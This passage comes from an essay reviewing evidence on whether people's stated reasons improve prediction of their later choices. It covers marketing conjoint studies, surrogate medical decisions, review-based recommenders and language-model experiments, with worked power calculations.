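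A separate count of each person's written reasons predicted 65.1% of held-out choices, about 3.5 percentage points more than the reasons inferred from that person's choices. A single count pooled over all participants also predicted 65.1%, so the personal explanations gave the predictor no useful information about how people differed.

Counting the reasons separately for each lottery problem worked much better, at 76.3%. Nobody faced the same problem twice, so those predictions relied entirely on what other people had written about it, and they were no better than predictions based on reasons inferred from choices. Fuławka and colleagues found that people's reasons depended far more on the problem than on the person. A standard set of gambles may leave little room for personal taste, whereas travellers differ in whether they fear flying or have a friend at their destination. The method also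 discards much of each explanation by reducing it to a list of 47 items.

### When giving a reason changes the next choice

Explaining a choice can also affect the next one. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) cites 1991 research by Wilson and Schooler among the evidence that putting reasons into words can change people's judgments and preferences. Ericsson and Simon's theory suggests that speaking one's thoughts aloud should not change them unless the instructions draw attention to something one would otherwise have ignored, as a request for reasons often does.

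Choosing between options can change how much people like them, even when they don't explain their choice. In experiments going back to the 1950s, people rate some options, choose between pairs of them and rate them again. As Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe, the ratings of the two options in a pair usually end up further apart, and researchers have replicated this finding many times. Some of this shift may not be a real change in preference. If the paired options had similar first ratings, and those ratings were imprecise, the choice will tend to reveal which option the person already preferred.

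A stated reason may predict a later decision because stating it helped cause that decision. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between cheap and fast flights and picks a cheap one by chance. Asked why, she writes that she is careful with money. If she then thinks of herself that way and takes the cheap flight 60% of the time instead of 50%, her stated reason is now a useful predictor, although it was false when she wrote it.

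Writing down reasons may change how a person chooses, which makes it harder to measure how much the reasons add to prediction. The choices-only baseline also uses choices from people who had to write reasons. If writing them made people more consistent, the baseline improves too, and the comparison misses that part of the effect. To detect it, researchers would have to ask a random half of the participants for reasons and compare how predictable the two halves become. Fuławka and colleagues found that their participants chose much like those in a large earlier study of the same gambles, with a correlation of 0.87 between the shares choosing each option. That makes a large shift in the average unlikely, but explaining one gamble could still have influenced a person's choice in the next.

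An assistant faces the same problem whenever it asks the traveller to explain her choices. Asking may improve its predictions partly because she then sticks to whatever reason she happened to give.

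## Did stated reasons improve prediction before language models?

Decades before language models, researchers in several fields tested whether people's statements about their preferences help predict their choices. Market researchers asked customers how much each product feature mattered to them. Medical researchers had patients tell relatives which treatments they would want. Recommender systems had written reviews as well as ratings. Few of these statements were stated reasons in the strict sense, because most did not explain a particular choice, but all gave a predictor information beyond the choices themselves.

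### Asking customers for their weights

Market researchers use *conjoint analysis* to infer a person's weights from her judgments of whole products. Respondents rate or rank product descriptions that differ in several features at once, or choose between them, and the researcher calculates fitted weights from their answers. The credit-card survey described earlier worked this way.

*Self-explicated* methods ask for the weights directly. In the usual version, as Green and Srinivasan (1990), in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, describe it, the respondent rates each level of a feature from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best. She then divides 100 points among the features according to their importance. Each level is worth

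importance × rating / 10

and the value of a product is the sum over its features.

Suppose the traveller gives price 60 points and duration 40. She rates the fares of $100, $370 and $750 from the earlier example at 10, 7 and 0, and the durations of about 4, 7 and 10 hours at 10, 6 and 0. The slow $100 flight is then worth 60, the non-stop flight 40, and the middle flight 42 + 24 = 66. The method predicts that she will take the middle flight, without any data on her past flight choices. Her numbers are a self-description, but like a good stated reason, they indicate which features matter to her and how much.

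Conjoint analysis needs many judgments from each person. In a typical commercial study of the 1980s, respondents evaluated 16 products with eight features, each at three levels. Those features require 16 separate weights, so the answers were barely enough to estimate them and too few to average out mistakes.

Direct questions also have problems. Green and Srinivasan cite a study in which MBA students ranked salary sixth in importance when asked directly, while conjoint analysis of their judgments put it first. People may also count the same thing twice if a survey asks separately about fuel consumption and economy. The question "How important is price?" is ambiguous, because price can matter a lot to someone in general but hardly affect their choice among three flights that cost about the same. Srinivasan therefore proposed asking how much a person would value the improvement from an attribute's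 worst available level to its best.

Early comparisons of the two approaches had mixed results. A 1984 article by Green summarised three studies in which conjoint analysis predicted held-out judgments better than people's stated ("self-explicated") weights did, but two other studies found the opposite. In 1988, Srinivasan used MBA students' stated weights to predict the jobs they chose a few months later. The predictions were slightly better than those from a form of conjoint analysis with an earlier year's students, though the difference was not statistically significant. Green and Srinivasan concluded that the two approaches predict about equally well.

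Two equally good predictors may contain the same information, so this doesn't show that stated weights add any information that choices don't already provide. *Hybrid* methods combine the two. In the version Green and Srinivasan describe, each respondent states her weights and then evaluates only a few whole products, such as three to nine. The researcher uses these evaluations to correct the stated weights for a whole segment of the market. Across seven comparisons, the hybrid predicted better than stated weights alone in six, but worse than ordinary conjoint analysis in five.

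Neither result shows how much the stated weights added to prediction. Ordinary conjoint analysis used more product evaluations from each person than the hybrid did, so it was not a choices-only baseline with the same history. The hybrid's lead over stated weights could come partly from other respondents' data, since its corrections applied to whole segments. But using data from similar people does not always help. Green and Helsen (1989), in *Cross-Validation Assessment of Alternatives to Individual-Level Conjoint Analysis*, tested two ways of averaging respondents' answers, and neither predicted better than weights fitted to each person separately.

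The most favourable evidence comes from a large national study, *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (1993). Models that combined answers to different kinds of questions consistently predicted choices better than models based on one kind. Some of the benefit may have come from practice, because having respondents first say how much each feature matters is a kind of warm-up. One hybrid, the commercial program Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, beat ordinary conjoint analysis when respondents had no warm-up task.

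### Better questions about the same weights

How researchers ask for weights can matter more than whether they ask. On a rating scale, people tend to call every feature important. Asking them to divide 100 points among the features forces trade-offs, but few people can do this sensibly with a dozen features.

Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, broke the task into smaller steps:

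1. The respondent rates the levels of each feature and ranks the features by importance.
2. She splits 100 points between two features at a time, starting with the top, middle and bottom of her ranking. A split of 75 to 25 means that the first feature matters three times as much.
3. The program estimates weights for the features it has asked about and fills in the rest from the ranking.
4. It then asks about the part of the ranking where this filling-in could be most wrong, and repeats the last two steps.

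For one person choosing a digital camera, the first three questions gave weights of 21.4 for resolution, 8.5 for battery life and 0.7 for video clips. Four features lay between resolution and battery life, and five between battery life and video clips. The possible error in each gap is half the difference in weight times the number of features inside it, or about 26 for the upper gap and 19 for the lower. The program therefore asked next about price, which was in the middle of the upper gap.

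The first experiment used cameras with 12 features and had 151 participants, mostly students. The second used laptops with 14 features and had 189 participants. Participants also ranked sets of four products, and the table shows how often each method predicted their first choice. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. All the methods also used participants' ratings of the feature levels.

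| Method | Other evidence about the person | Cameras | Laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-explication | Importance ratings | 44.9% | not tested |
| Adaptive Conjoint Analysis | Importance ratings and comparisons between partly described products | 39.8% | 46.2% |
| Fast polyhedral method | The same, with a different rule for picking comparisons | 44.0% | not tested |
| Fixed point-splitting | The same 21 pairs of features for everyone | not tested | 46.1% |
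| Adaptive self-explication | A ranking and point splits picked for each person | 60.6% | 54.2% |

The new method did best in both experiments. In the laptop experiment, its lead over Adaptive Conjoint Analysis shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added a population prior to both methods.

The ranking accounted for about half of the improvement with cameras. A ranking plus a single split between the top and bottom features predicted 51.9% of first choices. Handa and colleagues collected rankings that predicted poorly, but they did not collect ratings of the levels or a split of this kind.

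The participants who rated the importance of each camera feature also made 21 comparisons between cameras. Predictions from the ratings and comparisons together were slightly, but not significantly, worse than predictions from the ratings alone. Netzer and Srinivasan note that this agrees with a 1997 result by Srinivasan and a colleague. One explanation is that there were too few comparisons. The features had 42 levels in all, which leaves 30 values to estimate after fixing one level of each feature, more than 21 comparisons can determine.

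This comparison measures how much people's judgments of products add to their stated weights. It can't show how much stated weights add to judgments, which is the question here, because neither experiment tested a predictor that had only the judgments. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants made all the camera choices before stating their weights, so the camera experiment tested held-out decisions but not later ones.

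An assistant that reads free-text notes would have some of the same information in a much rougher form. The remark "it was cheap" names a feature without weighing it against another, so it resembles the importance ratings more than the point splits that predicted well. But travellers can also mention a friend on board or a dread of changing planes in their notes, which a survey with a fixed list of features would miss. The results do not show how well a model could infer trade-offs from a traveller's own words.

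### Telling a relative what one would want

When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors often ask a relative or friend, called a *surrogate*, to choose as the patient would have. Patients can prepare an *advance directive*, a document that records their wishes or names a surrogate. Researchers test surrogates by describing possible illnesses to a patient, asking which treatments she would want, and separately asking the surrogate to predict her answers.

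A 2006 review led by Shalowitz combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 predictions, mostly about treatments needed to keep the patient alive. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were not significantly more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed her wishes with them.

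Surrogates can predict accurately just by knowing what most patients want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug in 192 cases (96%). But 195 patients wanted the drug, so predicting that every patient would accept it would have been right more often. When the choice was between the drug and a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates were right in 174 cases. Predicting that every patient would refuse the procedure would have been right in 181.

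Researchers correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if surrogates gave the same mix of answers but matched them to patients at random. For the clot-dissolving drug, chance agreement is 95.1% and actual agreement was 96.0%, so κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Across the study's four scenarios, kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, although surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall.

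Families who talk about death may differ from other families in many ways, which weakens the review's finding about earlier discussions. Ditto and colleagues (2001) addressed this with a randomised trial in *Advance directives as acts of communication*. Surrogates in the control group predicted the patient's wishes without a directive. The other surrogates first read a directive completed by the patient, covering either specific medical scenarios or the patient's general values, and some also discussed it with the patient. None of these interventions made the surrogates' predictions significantly more accurate.

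A smaller trial in Portugal used a longer conversation. In *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (2022), Martins, Sousa and colleagues studied 58 palliative-care patients and their caregivers. Each patient answered 12 yes-or-no questions about treatment, and the caregiver answered them as the patient's surrogate. Half the pairs then spent 40 to 50 minutes with a doctor discussing the patient's answers, while the other half discussed only the patient's symptoms. The caregivers answered the same questions again a month later.

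Average agreement across the 12 questions rose from 70% to 76% after the discussions about wishes and fell from 72% to 69% in the other group. None of the changes on individual questions was statistically significant, but with 29 pairs in each group the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Caregivers who had talked through the patient's actual answers still answered about a quarter of the questions differently from the patient a month later. Martins and colleagues note that some caregivers may choose what they would want for themselves.

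Some studies have found a benefit. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs by Sulmasy, in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, though the families had not been assigned to talk. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs by Matheis-Kraft, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher predicted better than those who did not. Discussing values is closer to stating reasons than listing wanted treatments is. Two pilot studies of interviews led by trained facilitators also found that surrogates understood patients' wishes significantly better afterwards.

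Discussing the end of life has a clearer effect on surrogates' confidence than on their accuracy. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* reports that partners who had had such discussions were more confident that they were making the right decision, but suggests that the discussions might not make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* cites evidence that discussions make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know" without reliably making their answers more accurate.

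The baseline in these trials was what a relative already knew about the patient, often from decades together. A patient's explanation may add little to that knowledge, whereas a traveller's note could add much more to a history of only eight bookings. Surrogates also forget, and they have wishes of their own. A language model can reread a patient's exact words for each prediction, so the trials give little reason to expect it to fail in the same way. They do show that having a person's words can do little to improve a predictor's accuracy.

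A scenario-based directive also differs from a stated reason because it is a statement of intent, so it may already contain the answer the surrogate needs. A reason for an earlier choice would be most useful in cases that no directive covers.

### Adding reviews to ratings

Recommender systems offer a test with much more data and real consumer opinions. For example, a user might give a restaurant two stars and write that the food was good but the room was too loud. The rating stands in for her choice history, though it records how much she liked what she chose, and the review gives her reasons. The task is to predict how she will rate a restaurant she has not yet reviewed.

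A standard predictor that uses only ratings estimates each one as

average rating + user's tendency + item's tendency + p · q

The second term is positive for generous raters, and the third is positive for items that most people like. The list p describes the user's tastes and q describes the item, using features that the system learns from everyone's ratings. As in LoRe, nobody has to name these features in advance. If a user gives a restaurant two stars because it was noisy, the system could lower its estimate of how much she likes that type of food. Her review could prevent this mistake in the same way as the traveller's note about her meeting.

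Some methods use the review text as a *regulariser*, an extra condition during training that favours some estimates over others. For example, it can favour features that explain the words of the reviews as well as the ratings. Other methods feed the reviews into a neural network and predict ratings from its output. Both kinds of method must exclude the person's review of the item being predicted, because a phrase like "best meal of my life" would reveal the rating.

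Sachdeva and McAuley (2020), in *How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?*, re-examined this line of work. They found discrepancies in the published results, which arose partly because researchers had copied scores from earlier papers even when the experimental settings or how the data was prepared had changed. A new method could therefore appear better than an old one because the two had been tested under different conditions.

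In the researchers' own experiments, several of the most advanced review-based methods failed to beat existing baselines, especially outside a few narrow settings where reviews did help. This result undermines the general claim that reviews improve recommendations because they explain users' opinions, but reviews may still help under particular conditions. Researchers have since kept looking for such conditions. *Leveraging Review Properties for Effective Recommendation* (2021), for example, accounts for properties such as a review's length and age, so that a system need not treat every review as equally useful.

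Even where reviews improve prediction, the gain may come from other customers' reviews rather than the user's own reasons. A system that reads all of a restaurant's reviews also learns from other customers whether the restaurant is loud or has raised its prices. A fairer test would remove only the user's own reviews.

Reviews also differ from notes that a person writes for an assistant. Reviewers usually write for other customers, after trying the product, and describe how it turned out rather than why they picked it. They also choose which experiences to write about. The traveller's remark that she dreads changing planes might tell a predictor more about her next booking than a page-long review of the legroom.

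The older methods may have been poor at extracting meaning from reviews. A system that had to learn the meaning of "too loud for me" from the ratings in its dataset needed many similar reviews before it could use the phrase. A language model associates the phrase with a preference for quiet places before it sees the user's first rating. Sachdeva and McAuley's results are therefore stronger evidence against the methods of their time than against the usefulness of reviews. They also show why a new method needs to be compared with a well-tuned baseline on the same data.

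## Do people's written reasons help language models predict their later decisions?

Language models can already interpret ordinary remarks, so they should benefit more from a person's written reasons than older recommender systems did. A few experiments have tested whether reasons help by giving a model a person's past answers with and without them. The gains range from none to about nine percentage points, and the experiment with the largest gain lacked several important controls.

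### What a fair test needs

If a model predicts the traveller's bookings better with her notes than without them, the notes may have revealed something about her. A good experiment adds conditions to rule out other explanations.

| What the predictor receives | What the condition helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Her eight picks | The choices-only baseline |
| Her picks and her own notes | The full gain from adding notes |
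| Her picks, with notes by other people who made the same picks | How much of the gain anyone's notes would bring |
| Her picks, with machine-written notes | How much of the gain comes from spelling out what the picks imply |
| Her picks and some extra picks | Whether more choices would help as much as notes |

It is better to swap notes between people who picked the same flight from the same set than to shuffle them at random. A random shuffle could put a remark about a low fare beside an expensive flight. The contradiction might worsen the model's predictions and make a person's real notes seem more useful than they are. This control matters because a reason can help predict a person's choices without being specific to that person. In the lottery experiment by Fuławka and colleagues, reasons pooled over all participants predicted a person's choices as well as that person's own reasons did.

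Machine-written notes contain only what the model could have worked out from a person's picks and its general knowledge. If they help as much as her own notes, her words have added little. The extra picks should take her about as long to make as the notes took to write, so that comparing the two shows which is more useful for an assistant to request.

### How many predictions a test needs

Even a well-designed test can miss a real gain if it has too few predictions. Let D be the share of held-out decisions on which exactly one of the two predictors is right, and let d be the gain in accuracy from the notes. If D is 15% and d is 2 percentage points, the notes correct a mistake on 8.5% of decisions and introduce one on 6.5%.

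Score each decision +1 if only the predictor with notes is right, −1 if only the other one is, and 0 otherwise. The scores have an average of d and a variance of D − d², so their average over n decisions has a standard error (its typical random error) of √((D − d²)/n). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. For that, the gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

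n = 2.8² × (D − d²) / d² = 7.84 × 0.1496 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,900

With the same D, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 460 predictions, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 11,800. Testing the two predictors on separate sets of decisions would require many more. If both are right about half the time, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 9,800 decisions for each predictor.

This calculation treats every decision as independent, but if a person's notes help predict one of her decisions, they probably help predict her others too. If each person supplies 21 decisions, and scores for the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of decisions is multiplied by 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2. The test would then need almost 5,900 decisions from 280 people.

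### Reasons for survey answers

The pilot by Joshi and colleagues tested reasons that people had written themselves. The researchers recruited 100 people to answer 30 survey questions about food, economics and America in 2050. Participants explained their first nine answers, and GPT-4 predicted the other 21.

GPT-4 also wrote reasons for the same nine answers, using only the answers and some demographic facts. It wrote one set freely. For four other sets, the researchers told it to draw on life experiences or on a particular psychological theory.

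| What GPT-4 received | Accuracy on the other 21 answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 8.6% |
| Nine answers | 21.5% |
| Demographic facts | 24.3% |
| Demographic facts and nine answers | 39.4% |
| The same, with freely written machine reasons | 44.6% |
| The same, with the best set of machine reasons | 46.7% |
| The same, with the person's own reasons | 48.5% |

People's own reasons raised prediction accuracy by 9.1 points. The researchers' significance test implies a standard error of about 1 point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Length does not seem to explain it either. People's reasons averaged 41 tokens (words or parts of words), a third of the length of the best machine-written ones, and length had almost no correlation with accuracy across all the sets of reasons.

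The machine-written reasons cast more doubt on whether people's own words matter. The best set, which explained each answer by whether the person sees the world as safe, interesting and full of purpose, raised accuracy by 7.3 points without any further information from the person. If that result holds up, an assistant might predict decisions nearly as well by drafting the reasons itself and asking the person only to correct them, instead of asking the person to write them.

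The remaining 1.8 points were not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two kinds of reasons are equally good. The pilot included only 2,100 predictions, and detecting a 2-point gain would take at least 2,900 under the assumptions above. Picking the best of five sets after seeing the scores also favours the machine-written reasons. People's own reasons beat the set that GPT-4 wrote freely by a statistically significant 3.9 points.

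Some participants' reasons contain information that could help a model predict their answers to other questions. One participant thought that legal immigrants contribute little to economic inequality because capitalism creates it with or without them. That view could help with other questions about the economy. Another participant thought modern medical treatment was worth its cost, and cited a radio host who kept performing long after a heart-valve replacement. No model could have guessed this anecdote, but it reveals little about the participant's other opinions.

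### Refusals and wording

The 9.1-point gain is hard to interpret because reasons may have made GPT-4 more willing to answer. This version, from June 2023, often refused to give opinions, which probably also explains its score of 8.6% without any information about the person. Suppose a model is right on half the questions it answers, and a refusal counts as a mistake. If adding reasons cuts its refusals from 20% to 5%, its accuracy rises from 40% to 47.5%, even if it has learned nothing about the person.

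The main experiment by Joshi and colleagues shows that the wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. Models predicted ten survey answers for each of 750 people, and any reasons they were given were machine-written. The best set of reasons raised GPT-4's accuracy from 49.6% to 54.4%, and Mistral 7B gained about as much. But GPT-4 answered in the first person, as if it were the respondent, when it was given reasons, and in the third person when it wasn't. The researchers had chosen whichever wording worked better in each case, and they also reported the results with the other wording.

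| How GPT-4 answered | Without reasons | With machine-written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| In the first person | 32.1% | 53.1–54.4% |
| In the third person | 49.6% | 50.4–51.1% |

The ranges cover reasons written in the first and the third person. When the answer wording stayed the same, first-person reasons added more than 20 points, but third-person reasons added only 0.8 to 1.5. The first-person score without reasons was very low, which may again reflect refusals. This check did not cover the pilot, so part of the 9.1-point gain from people's own reasons could also come from wording. Repeating the pilot with a current model, identical wording and a separate count of refusals would resolve much of this doubt.

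The pilot also did not swap reasons between people or replace them with extra answers, two of the controls described above. Extra answers might have helped less than the reasons did, because answers beyond the eighth helped less than earlier ones in the main experiment. But that experiment used different people and questions, so it cannot replace a direct comparison.

Reasons that a model invents can also make predictions worse. GPT-4 predicted 100 people's film ratings with 34.8% accuracy from their demographics and earlier ratings. Adding reasons that a model wrote freely lowered this to 24.8%, while reasons that followed a theory of basic human values raised it to 39.9%. A plausible reason can still mislead the model about why someone liked a film. The dataset did not include the viewers' own explanations, which would have been a useful comparison.

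### Reasons for annotators' judgments

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that produced a cleaner comparison, though it involved judgments about language instead of preferences. In LeWiDi, short for "Learning with Disagreements", teams had to predict how particular annotators, people who label texts for research, would label new texts. Two of the four datasets included written explanations of the labels. Those two datasets each covered 500 items and had four annotators.

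In one of the two datasets, annotators rated how close two questions were in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. In one pair, one question was whether someone had seen an alien craft and the other was whether someone had ever seen an alien. The four annotators gave this pair scores of −3, −1, 4 and 5. The other dataset was for natural language inference, a task in which annotators decided whether a statement followed from a text, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label.

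Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, prompted a language model with ten of an annotator's past labels and had it predict that annotator's label for a new item. They tested this with and without the annotator's explanations of those labels. They chose the ten examples either for their similarity to the new item or to reflect the annotator's usual mix of labels.

| Model and choice of examples | Paraphrase error, without reasons | With reasons | Inference error, without reasons | With reasons |
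|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, similar items | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o, usual mix | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, similar items | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, usual mix | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, similar items | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, usual mix | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The paraphrase error is the average distance between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the 10-point range of the scale. The inference error is the share of yes-or-no decisions, one for each of the three labels, that the model got wrong.

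Explanations reduced the errors of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 by 0.01 or 0.02 in every comparison. Llama's errors stayed the same or fell slightly on paraphrases but rose by 0.01 and 0.03 on inference. Llama without explanations had the lowest inference error in the table, 0.22.

These effects are small. A reduction of 0.01 on the paraphrase task is a tenth of a point on a scale from −5 to 5. On the inference task, a reduction of 0.02 means correctly predicting about 12 more yes-or-no decisions out of roughly 600.

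The test sets were too small to measure such effects reliably, with 200 labels for paraphrases and 199 for inference. If the calculation above is a rough guide, 200 predictions can reliably detect only gains of about 7.5 points or more. The competition's organisers also treated systems as tied when a statistical test could not distinguish them, including two with errors of 0.228 and 0.272 on the inference task. This difference of 0.044 is more than twice the largest improvement from explanations.

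Errors fell in nine of the 12 comparisons, which is mildly encouraging. But the six comparisons on each dataset share the same 50 items and four annotators, so they are not independent. Leonardelli and colleagues nevertheless concluded that explanations "consistently contributed to stronger performance" on the two datasets. They noted that the three leading teams on individual predictions had all used explanations. However, those teams' systems differed in many other ways, and explanations did not consistently help Llama on the inference task.

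Explanations may add little to a set of past labels because the labels can already show the same habits. For example, one annotator gave a score of 0 to most unrelated question pairs, while other annotators gave them negative scores. This annotator's explanations reflected that way of using the scale. The models imitated the habit, and they never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely gave that score. But a model can learn the habit from the scores alone if its examples include a few zeros.

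Explanations sometimes helped more with another part of the competition, predicting how the four annotators' labels would be distributed. On the inference task, GPT-4o's error on the distribution fell from 0.44 to 0.38 when its examples reflected each annotator's usual mix of labels. Predicting the distribution is less relevant to an assistant that acts for one person, because a model can correctly predict that two of four people will disagree with the others and still be wrong about which two.

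The number of past examples mattered much more than the explanations did. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the system that won the competition overall. Its prompts included about 35 of an annotator's past paraphrase ratings, each with its explanation. Cutting these to one example raised the error from 0.119 to 0.216. On the inference task, cutting about 29 examples to one raised the error from 0.270 to 0.321.

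Every example came with an explanation, so this test does not show how much the reasons helped beyond the labels alone. Sorensen and Choi left that question for future work. They also limited each prompt to 3,000 tokens, so longer explanations left room for fewer past labels.

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) reports a far larger improvement on the inference dataset. A classifier given each annotator's identity had scored 70.5 out of 100 on F1, and two systems also trained to write the annotators' explanations scored 92.3 and 93.9. But the 70.5 comes from an earlier paper and was not rerun under the same conditions. Sarumi and colleagues also describe the training in a way that implies learning to write explanations did not change the classifier that predicts the labels, so it is hard to see how the explanations could have caused a gain of more than 20 points.

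### Recognising a person is not predicting her

People's explanations do contain stable patterns specific to the writer. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the same two datasets to test whether a program could tell the four annotators apart. They converted each label and its explanation into a list of numbers representing their meaning. Explanations of the same item tend to be similar whoever wrote them, so the researchers then removed as much of the labelled text's influence on these numbers as they could.

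On the inference dataset, a classifier identified the annotator from a single label and explanation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Given the average of 50 annotations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. Averaging removes much of what is specific to each item and keeps the annotator's consistent habits.

Part of this signal is writing style. One annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another used the first person and words such as "might" more often than the rest. After the researchers removed everything their measures of style could predict, they could still identify the annotators almost perfectly from groups of annotations. The signal therefore probably also includes how each person interprets the task, such as how much evidence they want before accepting that a statement follows from a text.

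Identifying someone is a different task from predicting her choices. The traveller's identity is already given when an assistant predicts her bookings. If she began every note with "honestly", that habit would make her notes easy to recognise but wouldn't help predict her next flight. Her notes can improve predictions only if they contain information about how she chooses that isn't already in her past choices.

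Chen and colleagues' models show that recognition can improve without better prediction. The researchers first fine-tuned a separate model on each annotator's labels and explanations. They then trained it to prefer that annotator's response to another annotator's response to the same item, a step they call "cross-annotator preference optimization" (CAPO). On the inference dataset, both responses in each pair had the same label, so the model had to learn from differences in the explanations.

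To measure recognition, they had another language model match each output to the most similar of the four annotators' real responses. The table shows the results for the inference dataset.

| Model | Training | Recognised as the right annotator | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Fine-tuning only | 30.0% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Fine-tuning and CAPO | 32.8% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning only | 28.2% | 51.2% |
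| Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning and CAPO | 29.7% | 51.2% |

CAPO made the outputs somewhat more recognisable, but label accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. On the paraphrase dataset, the share of exactly correct scores rose by one percentage point or less. All of these models learned from both explanations and labels, so the experiment does not measure how well they would have predicted without explanations.

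### Reviews, open questions and interviews

Product reviews offer only indirect evidence, because they rarely explain why someone chose a product. Tsai, Kraft and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLM Reasoning Enhances Personalized Recommender Systems*, tested the effect of withholding only the user's own reviews from a model, which is the fairer test suggested earlier.

PaLM 2-M, a Google language model, had to predict how an Amazon customer would rate a product from 1 to 5, given four to ten of the customer's past purchases with their rating and review of each. Each category had 500 test cases, with equal numbers of each rating, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

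| What the model used | Beauty products | Films and TV |
|---|---|---|
| All the information, with step-by-step reasoning | 37% | 40% |
| The same, without the customer's reviews | 21% | 28% |
| The same, without the customer's reviews or ratings | 19% | 20% |
| The same, without product descriptions | 21% | 28% |
| All the information, without step-by-step reasoning | 23% | 29% |
| No model, only the average of the customer's past ratings | 25% | 30% |

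Removing the reviews lowered the model's score by 16 points for beauty products and 12 points for films and TV. These drops are large enough to detect with 500 cases. But the model without reviews was a weak baseline. It did worse than a simple average of the customer's past ratings, so it was making poor use of the ratings it had.

Removing the product descriptions reduced accuracy by the same amounts as removing the reviews, and removing the reasoning step reduced it by nearly as much. This model apparently needed all three to do clearly better than the simple average. A stronger model might predict better from the ratings alone, and the reviews would then add less. The balanced test set also differs from ordinary shopping ratings. Over 60% of the original ratings were five stars, so always guessing five would have been right more often on the original data than the best model was on the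 balanced set.

Answers to open-ended questions are less like stated reasons. In a method called GATE (generative active task elicitation), a language model asks a user about her preferences and then predicts her decisions from the answers. The answers are mostly self-descriptions and opinions about hypothetical cases, which can be useful but do not explain choices the user has already made.

Interviews raise a similar difficulty. Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated individual people by giving a language model transcripts of long interviews about their lives. Such transcripts contain facts, memories and general opinions, and probably explanations of some decisions. Accurate predictions from them would show that a person's words are informative, but not how much her explanations add to a record of her choices.

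### A dataset large enough for a better test

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) introduced a dataset, Community Alignment, that could support a much stronger test. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose the best of four chatbot responses and, in 44% of the comparisons, stated their reasons for that choice. One annotator, for example, preferred a response for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at their own pace.

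The researchers' own experiments address a different problem. Chatbots tend to produce responses with similar values, so choices between them reveal little about how people differ. But the dataset has about 103,000 comparisons with explanations, far more than the studies above. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, enough for a short history and many held-out decisions. With ten held-out choices per person and the earlier assumptions about D and correlation, about 430 annotators would be enough to detect a 2-point gain.

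Researchers could also use the data to swap reasons between people who made the same choice, because at least ten annotators judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. A model could receive an annotator's past choices with explanations from others who picked the same responses. If those explanations improved the model's predictions as much as the annotator's own, the benefit would come from a better description of the responses rather than from knowledge about the person.

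Researchers would have to hold out whole conversations because each had two to four rounds of choices, and an explanation from one round could reveal what the annotator wanted in the next.

The results might not transfer directly to an assistant that reads a traveller's notes. The annotators were trained and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, and auditors checked their explanations. Few travellers would take as much care over a note about a flight. On the other hand, the responses in this dataset differ by design in the values they express, which should make the choices between them more informative. Reasons usually add less when a choice is already informative, so they could help an assistant more when its user has chosen between options that differ in many ways.

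## Can a model propose the reasons itself?

Few people will explain every choice they make, so it is tempting to have a language model write the explanations instead. A machine-written reason contains no new fact about the person. Suppose the traveller books a flight that is both cheaper and faster than the alternative, and a model writes "she wanted to save money" beside the booking. The model would have been just as likely to write this about someone who cared only about speed, because it would have had the same booking to go on. Once the choice history is fixed, the chance of the machine-written reason, r̂, is the same for every set of weights θ:

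P(r̂ | history, θ) = P(r̂ | history), and therefore P(θ | history, r̂) = P(θ | history)

A predictor that mistook r̂ for the traveller's own note would become surer that she cares about price without having any new evidence.

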